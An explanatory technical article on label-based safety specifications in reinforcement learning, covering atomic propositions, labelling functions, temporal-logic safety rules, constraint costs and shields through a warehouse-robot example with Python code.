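# Label-based safety specifications for reinforcement learning: atomic propositions, constraint costs and shields

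## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and labelled states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In many applications the agent must also behave safely. For example, a delivery robot should finish its deliveries without ever running into anyone. A label-based safety specification is one way to write down such safety requirements. It defines named yes-or-no facts, such as "the robot is in a spill" or "a human is near", and the safety rules refer only to these facts, not directly to coordinates, pixels or wheel speeds.

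### Agents, rewards and budgets

Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods to a delivery point across a floor it shares with people. The robot's control program is the agent, and everything else, including the robot's wheels, is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the robot's position and speed, where the people are and which patches of floor are wet. The agent receives an *observation*, which consists of the robot's sensor readings at that step. A puddle behind a shelf is part of the state but may be missing from the observation. The agent then picks an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each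 action given what the agent has observed. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot completes the job, fails or runs out of time.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial from Imperial College London, define it by a set of states S, an initial state, a set of actions A(s) for each state s, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, so that how the robot got there makes no difference. A reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 complete the learning problem, which is to find the policy with the largest expected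 value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The agent usually starts without knowing P or R and has to learn from experience. In the basic model the agent sees the whole state, so many papers use "state" and "observation" almost interchangeably. The difference matters when the agent cannot see part of the state, such as a puddle behind a shelf.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the cost cₜ, which measures harm and stays separate from the reward. MASA's *Core Concepts*, the introductory page of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning from the same Imperial College group, gives the constraint for an episode of T steps:

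E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(T−1)] ≤ B

E is the average over the episodes that a policy produces, and B is the budget. The agent seeks the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the inequality. Goodall and colleagues use a discounted version, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ_c^t, where the discount factor γ_c can differ from the one for reward.

A budget works well for limiting energy use or tyre wear, but poorly for a rule such as "never hit a person". Suppose a collision costs 1 and the budget B is 0.1. A policy that has one collision in every ten episodes then meets the constraint exactly, because the constraint limits only the average. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero rules out collisions, but any positive budget allows some. Discounting also lets a policy meet a small budget by delaying its collisions. With γ_c = 0.9, a collision at step 50 adds only about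 0.005 to the sum. Goodall and colleagues raise both problems, and add that a running total of costs obscures the meaning of the original requirement. A cost of 0.3 in a training log does not show whether the robot grazed a shelf or frightened a worker.

### Labelled states

Labels keep that meaning in view. An *atomic proposition* is a named fact that is either true or false at a given step. It is atomic in the sense that the rule language treats it as a single unit with no inner parts. Six of them are enough for the robot:

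- `spill`, `wash`, `clean_room` and `goal` are true when the robot is in a spill, at the washing station, in the clean room or at the delivery point. No two of these four places overlap.
- `human_near` is true when a person is within some fixed distance of the robot.
- `fast` is true when the robot's speed is above some fixed limit.

A *labelled MDP* is an MDP together with a set AP of atomic propositions and a *labelling function* L : S → 2^AP, where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, called the state's *label*. When the robot drives fast past a worker in an aisle, the label is {`fast`, `human_near`}. When it drives slowly along an aisle alone, the label is the empty set ∅.

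Six propositions have 64 subsets, but only 20 can occur because the robot can be in at most one of the four places. That leaves five possibilities for the place (one of the four, or none), times two for `human_near`, times two for `fast`. The warehouse may have millions of states, but the rules distinguish only 20 kinds. This compression is useful because a rule over labels carries over to a warehouse with a different floor plan, provided that someone writes a new L for it. However, a rule that uses only labels cannot distinguish between two states with the same label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the condition for rewards that the labelling function must preserve enough of the history for the sequence of labels to determine the reward and the end of the episode. Safety rules also depend on what the labels preserve, so if no proposition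 mentions forklifts, a rule over these labels cannot keep the robot away from them.

Over an episode the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and their labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … form the *label trace*. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace this way, without actions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines L on a whole transition (state, action, next state), so labels can also express facts such as "the robot braked hard". *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) defines L on states alone, which is enough for the robot's six propositions.

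The labelled state came to machine learning from model checking, a method for deciding whether a finite-state model of a program or circuit meets a formal specification. The model is a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states and transitions with a function that assigns to each state the properties that hold in it. A labelled MDP has the same function and adds actions and probabilities.

Two lines of work did much to bring labelled states into reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed the shield, a component that keeps a learning agent within a temporal-logic rule. Its worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton for this rule reads the valve action and a label that gives only the band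 of the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, or above 99. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who first proposed reward machines in 2018, used labels to define rewards instead. In their office gridworld, eight propositions mark the coffee, the mail, the office, the fragile decorations and four lettered locations. In one task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration. Both papers cite earlier attempts to combine temporal logic with learning.

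### Rules about time

Claims that use "never" or "before" are about a whole trace, so a single label cannot express them. They are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators, which specify when a formula must hold along the trace.

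| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `G φ` (always) | φ is true at this step and every later one | `G ¬spill`: the robot is never in a spill |
| `F φ` (eventually) | φ is true at this step or some later one | `F goal`: sooner or later the robot reaches the delivery point |
| `X φ` (next) | φ is true at the next step | `X ¬fast`: one step from now the robot is not fast |
| `φ U ψ` (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | `¬goal U wash`: the robot washes at some point and does not deliver before then |
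| `φ W ψ` (weak until) | `φ U ψ` is true, or φ stays true forever | `¬goal W wash`: the robot does not deliver before washing, though it may never wash |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step. If the first three labels are {`fast`}, ∅ and {`wash`}, then `fast U wash` is false, because at the second step the robot is neither fast nor washing. If the second label were {`fast`} instead, the formula would be true. The order of nested operators also matters. A robot that washes at every other step, forever, satisfies `G F wash` (at every step, it will wash again later) but not `F G wash` (from some step on, it washes at every step).

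A finite initial stretch of a trace's labels is a *bad prefix* for a rule if every continuation of it breaks the rule. A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. `G ¬spill` is a safety property because once the label `spill` has appeared, nothing that happens later can undo the breach. `F goal` is a *liveness property* and has no bad prefix, since even after a thousand steps without a delivery, the robot might still arrive at the next one. The slogan for safety is "nothing bad ever happens", and the slogan for liveness is "something good eventually happens". Anyone watching the trace can report a breach of a safety property after finitely many steps, but can never do so for `F goal`.

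LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but episodes end. This matters little for safety properties, because the finished episode is enough to show whether a bad prefix occurred. For `F goal`, someone has to decide how to count an episode that ended before the agent reached the delivery point.

Goodall and colleagues give a grammar that produces only safety formulas. It allows ∧, ∨, `X` and `G`, permits negation only directly in front of an atomic proposition, and excludes `F` and `U` because either can require that something eventually happens. The grammar also omits weak until (`W`), but the weak-until rules relevant here still pass the bad-prefix test. For example, `¬goal W wash` is violated only when the robot delivers before it has washed, and the violation can be detected at that step.

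### Three rules for the warehouse robot

The robot has three safety rules:

1. Never enter a spill: `G ¬spill`.
2. Never be fast while a human is near: `G ¬(fast ∧ human_near)`.
3. After a spill, do not enter the clean room before washing: `G (spill → (¬clean_room W wash))`.

All three rules are safety properties. The spill rule and the speed rule are *invariants*, meaning that one label is enough to detect a breach. The washing rule depends on history, since the label {`clean_room`} is usually harmless but is a breach when the robot has wet wheels. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same distinction between a rule that sets a minimum water level and one that requires a valve to stay open for three seconds.

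The washing rule matters only when the spill rule can fail, for instance when the designers treat spills as a cost with a positive budget, because a robot that never enters a spill never needs to wash. The rule needs weak until because ordinary until would oblige the robot to wash after every spill, even if it never went near the clean room again, and that obligation is a liveness property. The rule also relies on the assumption that the four places do not overlap. If the washing station stood inside the clean room, one step could carry both `wash` and `clean_room`, and a robot that rolled in with wet wheels would satisfy the formula.

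Here is an episode of five steps, with the labels worked out by hand.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot drives fast down an empty aisle | {`fast`} |
| 1 | It slows down and rolls into a puddle | {`spill`} |
| 2 | It continues slowly along an aisle, alone | ∅ |
| 3 | It enters the clean room slowly, with a technician close by | {`clean_room`, `human_near`} |
| 4 | It reaches the delivery point, slowly and alone | {`goal`} |

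The spill rule fails at step 1. The speed rule holds because the robot is fast at step 0 and near a human at step 3, but never both at once. The washing rule fails at step 3, but that step's label alone doesn't show the failure, because the same entry into the clean room would have been allowed if the label at step 2 had been {`wash`}. `F goal` is satisfied at step 4, so this episode would count as a success under a reward function that rewards only deliveries.

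With rules in this form, a designer can replace the cost budget with a limit on the probability of breaking a rule. Goodall and colleagues seek the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose label trace satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0, the rule must hold with probability 1, while a positive ε allows it to fail with probability up to ε. Two policies can have the same expected cost but different probabilities of breaking a rule. Suppose each step with a breach costs 1, and one policy breaks a rule on one step in every tenth episode while another breaks it on ten steps in every hundredth episode. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per episode, but the probability of a breach in an episode is 10% for the first and 1% for the second. A designer who sets ε at 5% would therefore reject the first policy and accept the second.

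Whichever kind of limit the designer picks, the information takes the same route:

**state or observation → label → cost, monitor, shield or reward**

In formal papers, the labelling function usually takes the state as input, while in MASA it takes the observation. A cost function turns each label into a number that counts toward the budget. A monitor processes the labels in order and tracks what a rule depends on. For the washing rule, it tracks whether the robot has been in a spill since it last washed. A shield uses the labels to block unsafe actions, and a reward machine uses them to determine the agent's reward.

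## Building a labelling function and choosing its propositions

A labelling function is usually a short piece of code. The hard part is choosing its propositions and their thresholds. So far, the warehouse robot's propositions contain phrases such as "within some fixed distance" and "above some fixed limit". A designer has to replace these phrases with sensor readings and numbers, and that choice determines which accidents the safety rules can cover.

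### From sensor readings to a label

The designer starts by choosing variables. For the robot, these are its position on the floor plan, its speed, its distance from the nearest person and the reading of a moisture sensor under the chassis. Each proposition then needs a yes-or-no test on these variables. For `human_near` the test is whether the nearest person is less than 1.5 m away, and for `fast` it is whether the speed is above 1 m/s. The washing station, the clean room and the delivery point are each a rectangle on the floor plan, and the test is whether the robot's position is inside it. The function runs every test and returns the set of propositions whose tests passed.

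MASA's *Labelling Function*, the documentation page for this part of the library, specifies the same interface. The designer supplies a Python function that takes one observation and returns a collection of strings, each naming a proposition that is true. The robot's function takes about ten lines:

```python
def label_fn(obs):
    x, y = obs["position"]                          # metres
    labels = {name for name, (x0, y0, x1, y1) in ZONES.items()
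              if x0 <= x < x1 and y0 <= y < y1}
    if obs["floor_wet"] and "wash" not in labels:
        labels.add("spill")
    if obs["human_distance"] < 1.5:                 # metres
        labels.add("human_near")
    if obs["speed"] > 1.0:                          # metres per second
        labels.add("fast")
    return labels
```

The `ZONES` table has one rectangle each for `wash`, `clean_room` and `goal`. The spill test excludes the washing station because the floor there is always wet. When the robot drives at 1.4 m/s down a dry aisle with a worker 1.2 m away, the function returns {`human_near`, `fast`}. At 0.8 m/s in an empty aisle, it returns the empty set, which MASA accepts as a valid label.

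MASA calls this function through a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment. In the MASA source code, the wrapper applies the function to the new observation after every reset and every step, and stores the result in the dictionary of extra information returned with the observation. It leaves the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode signals unchanged. An episode with T actions produces T + 1 labels, because the reset produces one before the first action.

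The wrapper doesn't check the returned names against a list of allowed propositions, so if the designer types `Spill` in the function and `spill` in the rule, the program raises no error and the rule never fires. If the function returns the bare string `"spill"` instead of a list that contains it, the wrapper turns it into the set {`s`, `p`, `i`, `l`}, because Python treats a string as a sequence of characters. In both cases the logs record no spill entries, even when the robot enters a spill. A test that places the robot in each zone and checks the label would catch both mistakes.

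MASA's documentation strongly recommends that the function be deterministic, so that the same observation always gets the same label. Otherwise, a designer who replays a recorded episode may find different breaches from those in the original run. The documentation also advises against keeping memory inside the function. The washing rule requires remembering whether the robot's wheels are wet, and this memory belongs in a monitor. If the function instead used a global variable `wet_wheels` that a spill switches on and the washing station switches off, the variable would survive a reset, so a robot that finished one episode with wet wheels would start the next one with them. Two simulated robots training in the same process would also share the variable.

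Propositions are also easier to reuse when they name facts instead of verdicts. MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos* follows this convention in a gridworld where the dangerous cell has the label `blue`, and only the cost function treats blue as harmful. Some of the library's other examples use a proposition called `unsafe`, which combines the fact and the verdict. If the warehouse robot had a single `unsafe` proposition for both spills and speeding near people, a log would not show which had happened, and relaxing one rule would mean changing the labelling function.

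### Labels for actions and transitions

The function above describes a single moment, but some safety rules concern what the robot does or how its situation changes. Published definitions of L use different inputs.

| Input of L | What a proposition can express | Example |
|---|---|---|
| state s | a condition at one step | a person is near |
| state s and action a, through separate functions | a condition, and a command with a fixed meaning | methane is present; the pump is on |
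| pair (s, a) | a command whose meaning depends on the situation | the robot steers toward a person |
| transition (s, a, s′) | a change, or the outcome of an action | the robot braked hard |

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses separate functions for states and actions. In one example, a mine has a pump that prevents flooding but could ignite methane. The state function determines whether `highwater` and `methane` are true, and the action function determines whether `pump` is true. The rules are `G (highwater → X pump)` and `G (methane → X ¬pump)`, so the pump must run on the step after high water and be off on the step after methane.

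This works well because "pump on" means the same thing in every state. The meaning of "turn left" depends on the state, since it brings the robot closer to a person only if the person is on the left. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) applies L to observation-action pairs, so one proposition can depend on both.

To describe the outcome of an action, L must label the transition (the state before the step, the action and the state after) rather than a single state. A robot pushing against a heavy shelf may have the same position and speed before and after the step as a robot standing still, so L needs the action as an input to distinguish them. Detecting hard braking requires the speed before and after the step. The first step of an episode has no preceding transition, so *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses empty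 placeholders for the missing state and action when labelling the initial state.

The labelling function's input also determines when the label is available. A shield can compute a label on (s, a) for each candidate action before the robot moves, and block any labelled unsafe. A label on (s, a, s′) is only available after the robot has moved, unless the shield has a model that predicts s′. A label computed after the move can still be used in a cost or a reward.

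MASA's wrapper passes only the new observation to the labelling function, so a designer who wants a `braked_hard` proposition can add the previous speed to the observation. More generally, any transition label can become a state label if the state also stores the previous state and action. This can enlarge the state space from |S| states to as many as |S|² × |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. For a floor with 100 cells and 5 actions, the limit is 50,000, though far fewer combinations can occur if the robot only moves to neighbouring cells.

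### Testing whether the vocabulary is sufficient

Before tuning thresholds, the designer should check that the propositions can express the intended rule at all. Let h be a history of the robot's states, L(h) its label trace, and V(h) the verdict that a fully informed safety officer would give. The vocabulary is sufficient for the rule if, for all histories h and h′,

L(h) = L(h′) implies V(h) = V(h′)

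If two histories have the same label trace but should get different verdicts, any formula, cost function or monitor over these labels is wrong about one of them, because it receives the same input and gives the same output for both. If there is no such pair, a rule can be correct by giving each label trace the verdict that all its histories share.

That rule may still be too complicated for the usual tools. For example, "the robot has visited the washing station at least as often as it has entered a spill" depends only on the trace of `wash` and `spill`. But checking it requires a count with no upper limit, so it can't be written as an LTL formula or checked by a finite monitor.

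Nobody can compare all pairs of histories in a real warehouse, but for an invariant, comparing single states is enough. For each label, the designer looks for the most and least dangerous states that receive it. If the safety officer would judge those two states differently, a proposition is missing.

### A robot that cannot stop in time

Applying this test to the label {`fast`} exposes a gap in the speed rule, `G ¬(fast ∧ human_near)`. The most harmless state with this label is a robot driving fast with nobody in sight. One of the most dangerous is a robot driving at 2 m/s straight toward a worker standing 1.8 m away. The worker is beyond the 1.5 m threshold, so `human_near` is false and the robot satisfies the rule.

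A robot that brakes at a constant b metres per second squared from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. With b = 1 and v = 2, that is 2 m, so even if the robot brakes immediately, it hits the worker at about 0.6 m/s unless the worker moves. The speed rule is breached about 0.16 seconds after braking begins, when the distance drops to 1.5 m. At that point, the robot is still moving at 1.84 m/s and needs 1.7 m to stop.

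This problem occurs whenever the robot is faster than about 1.73 m/s, the speed at which it needs exactly 1.5 m to stop. The rule also allows a robot to be 0.3 m from a person while moving at 0.9 m/s, because it isn't `fast`, even though it needs about 0.4 m to stop.

Moving the two thresholds would not solve the problem neatly, because the danger depends on the relation between speed and distance. A better repair is to add a proposition that tests this relation directly. Let d be the distance to the nearest person and τ the delay before the brakes respond. Then `cannot_stop` is true when

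v·τ + v²/(2b) ≥ d

and the new rule is `G ¬cannot_stop`. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot at 2 m/s needs 2.4 m. If the designer also wants to allow for a person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, that person covers another 3.3 m in the 2.2 seconds before the robot stops, so the required distance rises to 5.7 m. The original speed rule can stay as well, since people may not want a robot to drive past them quickly even if it could stop.

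The new proposition has another advantage. If `cannot_stop` is false, the brakes respond at once (τ = 0) and the person is standing still, the robot can keep the proposition false by braking. Every metre it travels while braking reduces both d and v²/(2b) by one metre, so the margin d − v²/(2b) stays constant. Under the old rule, a robot could comply at one step and have no way to comply at the next. If the brakes respond late, the new proposition keeps this advantage only if τ is the remaining delay, which falls to zero once the brakes respond. With a fixed τ, `cannot_stop` can become true during braking even though the robot will stop in time.

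The same relation matters when computing a shield for continuous motion. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that does this, divides the state space into finitely many cells and determines which actions are allowed in each. In a grid over speed and distance, the cell with speeds from 1.5 to 2 m/s and distances from 1.5 to 2 m contains some states from which the robot can stop and others from which it can't. A cautious shield has to treat the whole cell as dangerous or divide it into smaller ones.

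Alternatively, the designer can transform the state space before drawing the grid. If the axes are speed and the margin d − v²/(2b), the boundary between safe and unsafe states is the straight line where the margin is zero. Cell edges can follow that line, so a coarse grid is enough.

### Harm, warnings and safety margins

`cannot_stop` gives a warning before any harm occurs. An example in MASA's *Cost Function* assigns different costs to `collision`, which is a harm, and `near_obstacle`, which is a warning.

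A harm proposition is easy to justify because collisions are what people want to prevent. But it becomes true only after the damage, so an agent that learns from it alone has to collide many times before it learns to keep away. A warning proposition gives earlier and more frequent information, but it can forbid harmless behaviour. For example, if an aisle is 1.2 m wide and `near_obstacle` means "less than 1 m from a shelf", the rule `G ¬near_obstacle` keeps the robot out of the aisle.

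If a system has no model for predicting harm, its labels have to include warnings. In MASA's Pac-Man environments, the only safety label is `ghost`, which is true when the player and the ghost are in the same cell. A shield with a model of the ghost's movements can use this harm label to work out several steps ahead which moves are dangerous.

Recording both types also lets the designer check how well the warning predicts the harm. If several collisions in the log had no `near_obstacle` label in the preceding two seconds, the warning threshold is too small. If thousands of warnings never led to a collision, the threshold may be too large, though good driving would produce the same pattern.

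In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) derive warning thresholds from a model of the environment. For each state and action, they compute the probability of breaking the safety rule within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. They summarise the results in decision trees. In their example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. The trees classify the state as critical because the distance is between 3 m and 10 m, and allow only braking because it is less than 5 m. If the agent kept its speed, it would be at position 5 on the next step and would collide within two more steps even if it then braked.

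By default, each test in these trees compares one variable with a constant, so a tree can only approximate a curve such as v²/(2b) with a staircase of thresholds. Rieder and colleagues let users supply their own predicates, so a designer could add `cannot_stop`.

A designer can also build a safety margin into the proposition by hand. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues) does this for Alshiekh and colleagues' 100-litre hot-water tank, where the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Its rules allow the valve to be open only if the level is at most 93 litres, and closed only if it is at least 4 litres. Water enters at up to 2 litres per second, so if the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 in three seconds. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second, so if the valve closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 1 in that time.

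However, the printed rules apply the 93-litre limit at every second, including the seconds when the valve has to stay open. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can be 95 one second later. The valve then cannot stay open because the tank is too full, and cannot close because it has not been open long enough. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, but these thresholds do not guarantee it. The 93-litre limit should apply only to the decision to open the valve.

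Adding a margin for sensor error to a proposition's threshold can make the log overstate how often the robot breaches a safety requirement. Suppose the site's written requirement is that the robot stay at least 1.5 m from people, and its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 m. A threshold of 1.7 m catches every case in which a person is really within 1.5 m, but it also counts some cases in which the person is 1.8 m away. With two propositions, the shield can use the 1.7 m threshold to act early, while the log uses the 1.5 m threshold to give the best available estimate of the number of breaches.

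### How many propositions to use

A set of k propositions allows up to 2^k labels, but relations between the propositions usually rule out many combinations, as they do for the robot's six. If `near_obstacle` is true in every collision, adding both `collision` and `near_obstacle` triples the number of labels instead of quadrupling it. A log entry with `collision` but not `near_obstacle` would then mean that the labelling function has a bug.

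Real vocabularies can be larger. *AutoSpec* (2026), a system that learns safety rules for agents built on large language models, uses 16 to 24 predicates for each application domain. Twenty-four predicates could produce almost 17 million different labels. The rules remain readable because each combines selected predicates into conditions and exceptions, so nobody has to consider every label.

A coarse vocabulary is easy to check because a safety officer can go through all 20 of the robot's labels in an afternoon and decide which are acceptable. It is also more likely to give the same label to a harmless state and a dangerous one. A finer vocabulary reduces that risk, but each new proposition adds another threshold that could be wrong and more labels that rarely occur in testing.

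Adding thresholds does not always help. In the braking example, suppose the designer replaces `fast` and `human_near` with four speed thresholds and four distance thresholds. These eight propositions divide speed and distance into five bands each, which gives 25 combinations. Some combinations still contain both states from which the robot can stop and states from which it can't. The single proposition `cannot_stop` separates these two kinds of state exactly.

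Varricchione and colleagues point out that safety rules and learning agents can use separate sets of features, so a proposition can depend on data the agent doesn't receive. For example, the warehouse could use images from a ceiling camera to determine `human_near` without giving them to the agent.

### Simplifying the state without losing the labels

A shield can use labels to check whether the current state breaks a rule, but to look ahead it also needs information about what can happen next. The full state contains this information, along with many details that don't affect safety. State abstraction removes such details by treating groups of states as one. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that abstraction methods differ in which aspects of behaviour they preserve.

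One strict method is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it for ordinary MDPs, two states s and s′ can belong to the same group only if every action gives the same reward in both, and gives the same probability of moving into each group C. For safety rules, equal labels take the place of equal rewards:

- L(s) = L(s′)
- Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a) for every action a and every group C, where both sums are over the states u in C.

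MASA's *Safety Abstractions Pacman Coins* gives an example of how much an abstraction can reduce the number of states a shield must model. In its small Pac-Man game, the player and the ghost have 4,624 combinations of positions and directions. The game also has 70 places where a coin may or may not remain, so an exact model of the task could need up to 4,624 × 2^70 states. Coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches the player, so the shield can use a model with 4,624 states while the agent still observes the coins.

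Removing a variable from the model can leave every label correct but make the shield's predictions wrong. Removing the coins would do this for `ghost` if the ghost moved faster once only a few coins were left. Similarly, a designer might remove the weight of the warehouse robot's load because it doesn't appear in any of the six original propositions. But if a heavy load reduces the braking rate b from 1 to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 2 m/s doubles from 2 m to 4 m.

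*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents tempestpy, a tool that can do part of this work. It computes shields from a simplified model containing only the state features relevant to the safety rule. By the reasoning above, these have to include the features in the labelling function and those that influence future labels, such as the weight of the load.

*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) learns the groups from example transitions, for instance by fitting a decision tree. If the result is a valid bisimulation, checking a temporal-logic formula on the groups gives the same answer as checking it on the original system. The learned groups are "stutter-insensitive", meaning they do not record how many steps the system spends in the same condition, so they are unsuitable for a rule that counts steps, such as keeping a valve open for three seconds.

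### Learning and inventing propositions

Some recent methods find the propositions automatically. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn a labelling function and a reward machine together, without labels or rewards, from an expert's policy, which gives the probability of each action after each history of states.

If the expert reaches the same cell by two different routes and then acts differently, the reward machine must be in a different internal state each time, because only the history differs. Shehab and colleagues turn every such pair of histories into a constraint. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then finds the labelling functions and reward machines that fit.

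One of their experiments uses a 16-cell warehouse where a robot carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. The method found 12 solutions from histories of up to nine steps, and they differed only in the names of the labels and machine states. All 12 separated the pickup point, the drop-off point, the danger zone and the remaining floor.

The number of constraints grows quickly. In a second task, where the robot patrols four rooms in order, histories of up to nine steps produced about 414 million pairs, which used nearly 25 GB of memory. When the program examined only the pairs it selected as most informative, it needed about 292,000 and could use histories of up to 13 steps. This method found the correct solutions in 96.6% of trials with the larger of two sample sizes.

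Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method. It assumes a small, discrete environment and full knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. The method can also learn only distinctions that affect what the expert does, which limits its use for safety. If the expert doesn't know that a patch of floor is weak and drives over it normally, no constraint will separate that patch from the rest. The learned labels also have no meaningful names, so a person has to work out which one marks the danger zone.

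*SkillWrapper* (2025), a robot planning system, instead adds a proposition when the existing ones can't explain the robot's observed successes and failures. For example, a robot may try to stack one object on another in two situations that its current propositions describe identically, and succeed in only one. SkillWrapper then prompts a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to suggest a proposition that distinguishes the two situations. It tests the suggestion on all observed transitions before adding it to the vocabulary.

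This procedure nearly automates the sufficiency test, and warehouse staff could apply the same idea to accident reports. If two trips have the same label trace but one ended with an injured worker, the difference suggests a new proposition, such as `heavy_load`. The foundation model in SkillWrapper also evaluates the propositions it generates, so its mistakes can produce wrong labels.

### Hazards that nobody named

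All of these methods need some evidence of the difference they are meant to capture. If nobody has named a hazard and it has not yet affected any recorded outcome or behaviour, nothing that relies on labels can detect it.

Suppose a loose cable lies across an aisle and none of the robot's propositions mentions cables. Driving over the cable gets the same label as driving along a clear aisle, ∅, which means only that none of the propositions is true, not that the robot is safe. The cost function therefore returns the same cost in both cases, the monitor stays in the same state, and a shield whose model leaves out cables allows the same actions. If the aisle is a shortcut, the agent will learn to use it, and the training log will show no breaches.

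MASA's *Create a New Environment* gives a small example of this. A delivery agent can reach its goal in two moves, through either a safe cell or a spill, and earns a reward of 1 either way. The route through the spill has a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0. If a programmer deletes the two lines that add the `spill` label, both routes have a cost of 0 and look equally good.

An unnamed hazard can also make a rule require the wrong action. Georgescu and colleagues' mine pump specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Their system checks this assumption while the pump is running and revises the specification if the assumption fails, because the original shield's behaviour is then undefined. It can check this because both conditions have names. If the mine filled with hydrogen, which is also flammable, the label during a flood would be just {`highwater`}.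 The system would detect no failed assumption, and the rule `G (highwater → X pump)` would require the pump to run.

Methods that learn rules from a fixed vocabulary have the same limitation. AutoSpec records which of its predicates hold for each event in an agent's log and learns rules from those records. If a safe log and an unsafe one have identical records, no rule over these predicates can separate them, however many examples the system receives.

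To find a missing proposition, designers need evidence from outside the labelling function, such as injury reports, damaged goods, maintenance records or video of trips that broke no rule. For the cable, the first sign might be a worn wheel or a complaint from a worker whose scanner lost power. Once someone links that sign to the robot's route, the designer can add a `cable` proposition if one of the robot's sensors can detect cables.

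## Turning labels into constraint costs

Adding a proposition such as `cable` has no effect on training until someone decides how much it matters. In a constrained MDP, the designer makes that decision with a *cost function*, which maps every possible label to a number:

c : 2^AP → ℝ

The cost at step t is c(L(sₜ)), so the state affects the cost only through its label. For the spill rule, c_spill is 1 if the label contains `spill` and 0 otherwise. For the speed rule, c_speed is 1 if the label contains both `fast` and `human_near`, and 0 otherwise. The washing rule has no such function because it depends on history, so computing its cost requires a monitor with memory.

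### Costs that depend only on labels

This is a strict convention in MASA, and the library's code follows it. At each step, a constraint object receives only the current set of propositions, not the robot's position or camera images.

Defining costs over labels lets several constraints share a vocabulary. The warehouse can give c_spill a budget of one step per trip and c_speed a budget of zero. A maintenance team could define a third cost over `spill` and `wash` to estimate how fast the wheels corrode. If the site later changes any of these numbers, the designer can recalculate the cost of every old episode from its stored label trace, without running the simulator again.

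Defining the cost on labels also makes it easy to audit. For the robot, c_spill + c_speed is a table with 20 rows, one per label. Twelve labels cost 0, seven cost 1, and {`spill`, `fast`, `human_near`} costs 2. A safety officer can check the whole table without reading the environment's code, but this check does not show whether the sensors produce the right labels.

A drawback of computing constraint costs from labels is that driving fast past a worker incurs a cost of 1 whether the gap is 1.4 m or 0.2 m, unless another proposition distinguishes the two cases.

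The label that MASA produces at each reset also counts toward the total, so an episode that starts in a spill has a cost of 1 before the agent acts.

### Binary and graded costs

With a binary cost such as c_spill, the total for an episode is the number of steps that the robot spends in spills. A graded cost gives different facts different weights. MASA's documented example adds 10 when the label contains `collision` and 0.1 when it contains `near_obstacle`, so 100 steps near an obstacle cost as much as one collision. (A collision step normally has both propositions and costs 10.1.)

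These weights set an exchange rate between harms, which can have unwelcome results. Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. The first runs beside shelving, with 40 steps near an obstacle and no collisions, and costs 4. The second crosses open floor, where the robot hits something on three trips out of ten but is otherwise never near an obstacle. If each collision lasts one step, the expected cost is 0.3 × 10.1, or about 3. Under a budget of 3.5, the agent may take the second route on every trip, but not the first.

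The exchange rate between time near an obstacle and a collision also depends on the length of a step. 100 steps near an obstacle last ten seconds at 10 steps per second, but only two seconds at 50. If a programmer raises the control rate from 10 to 50 steps per second without changing the cost per step, the same drive past a shelf accumulates five times the cost, while a collision that registers in a single step has the same cost as before.

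To choose the weights, a designer can ask how many seconds near a shelf the site's operators would accept to avoid one collision. If no reduction in time near shelves could justify a collision, the two facts should have separate cost functions and separate budgets.

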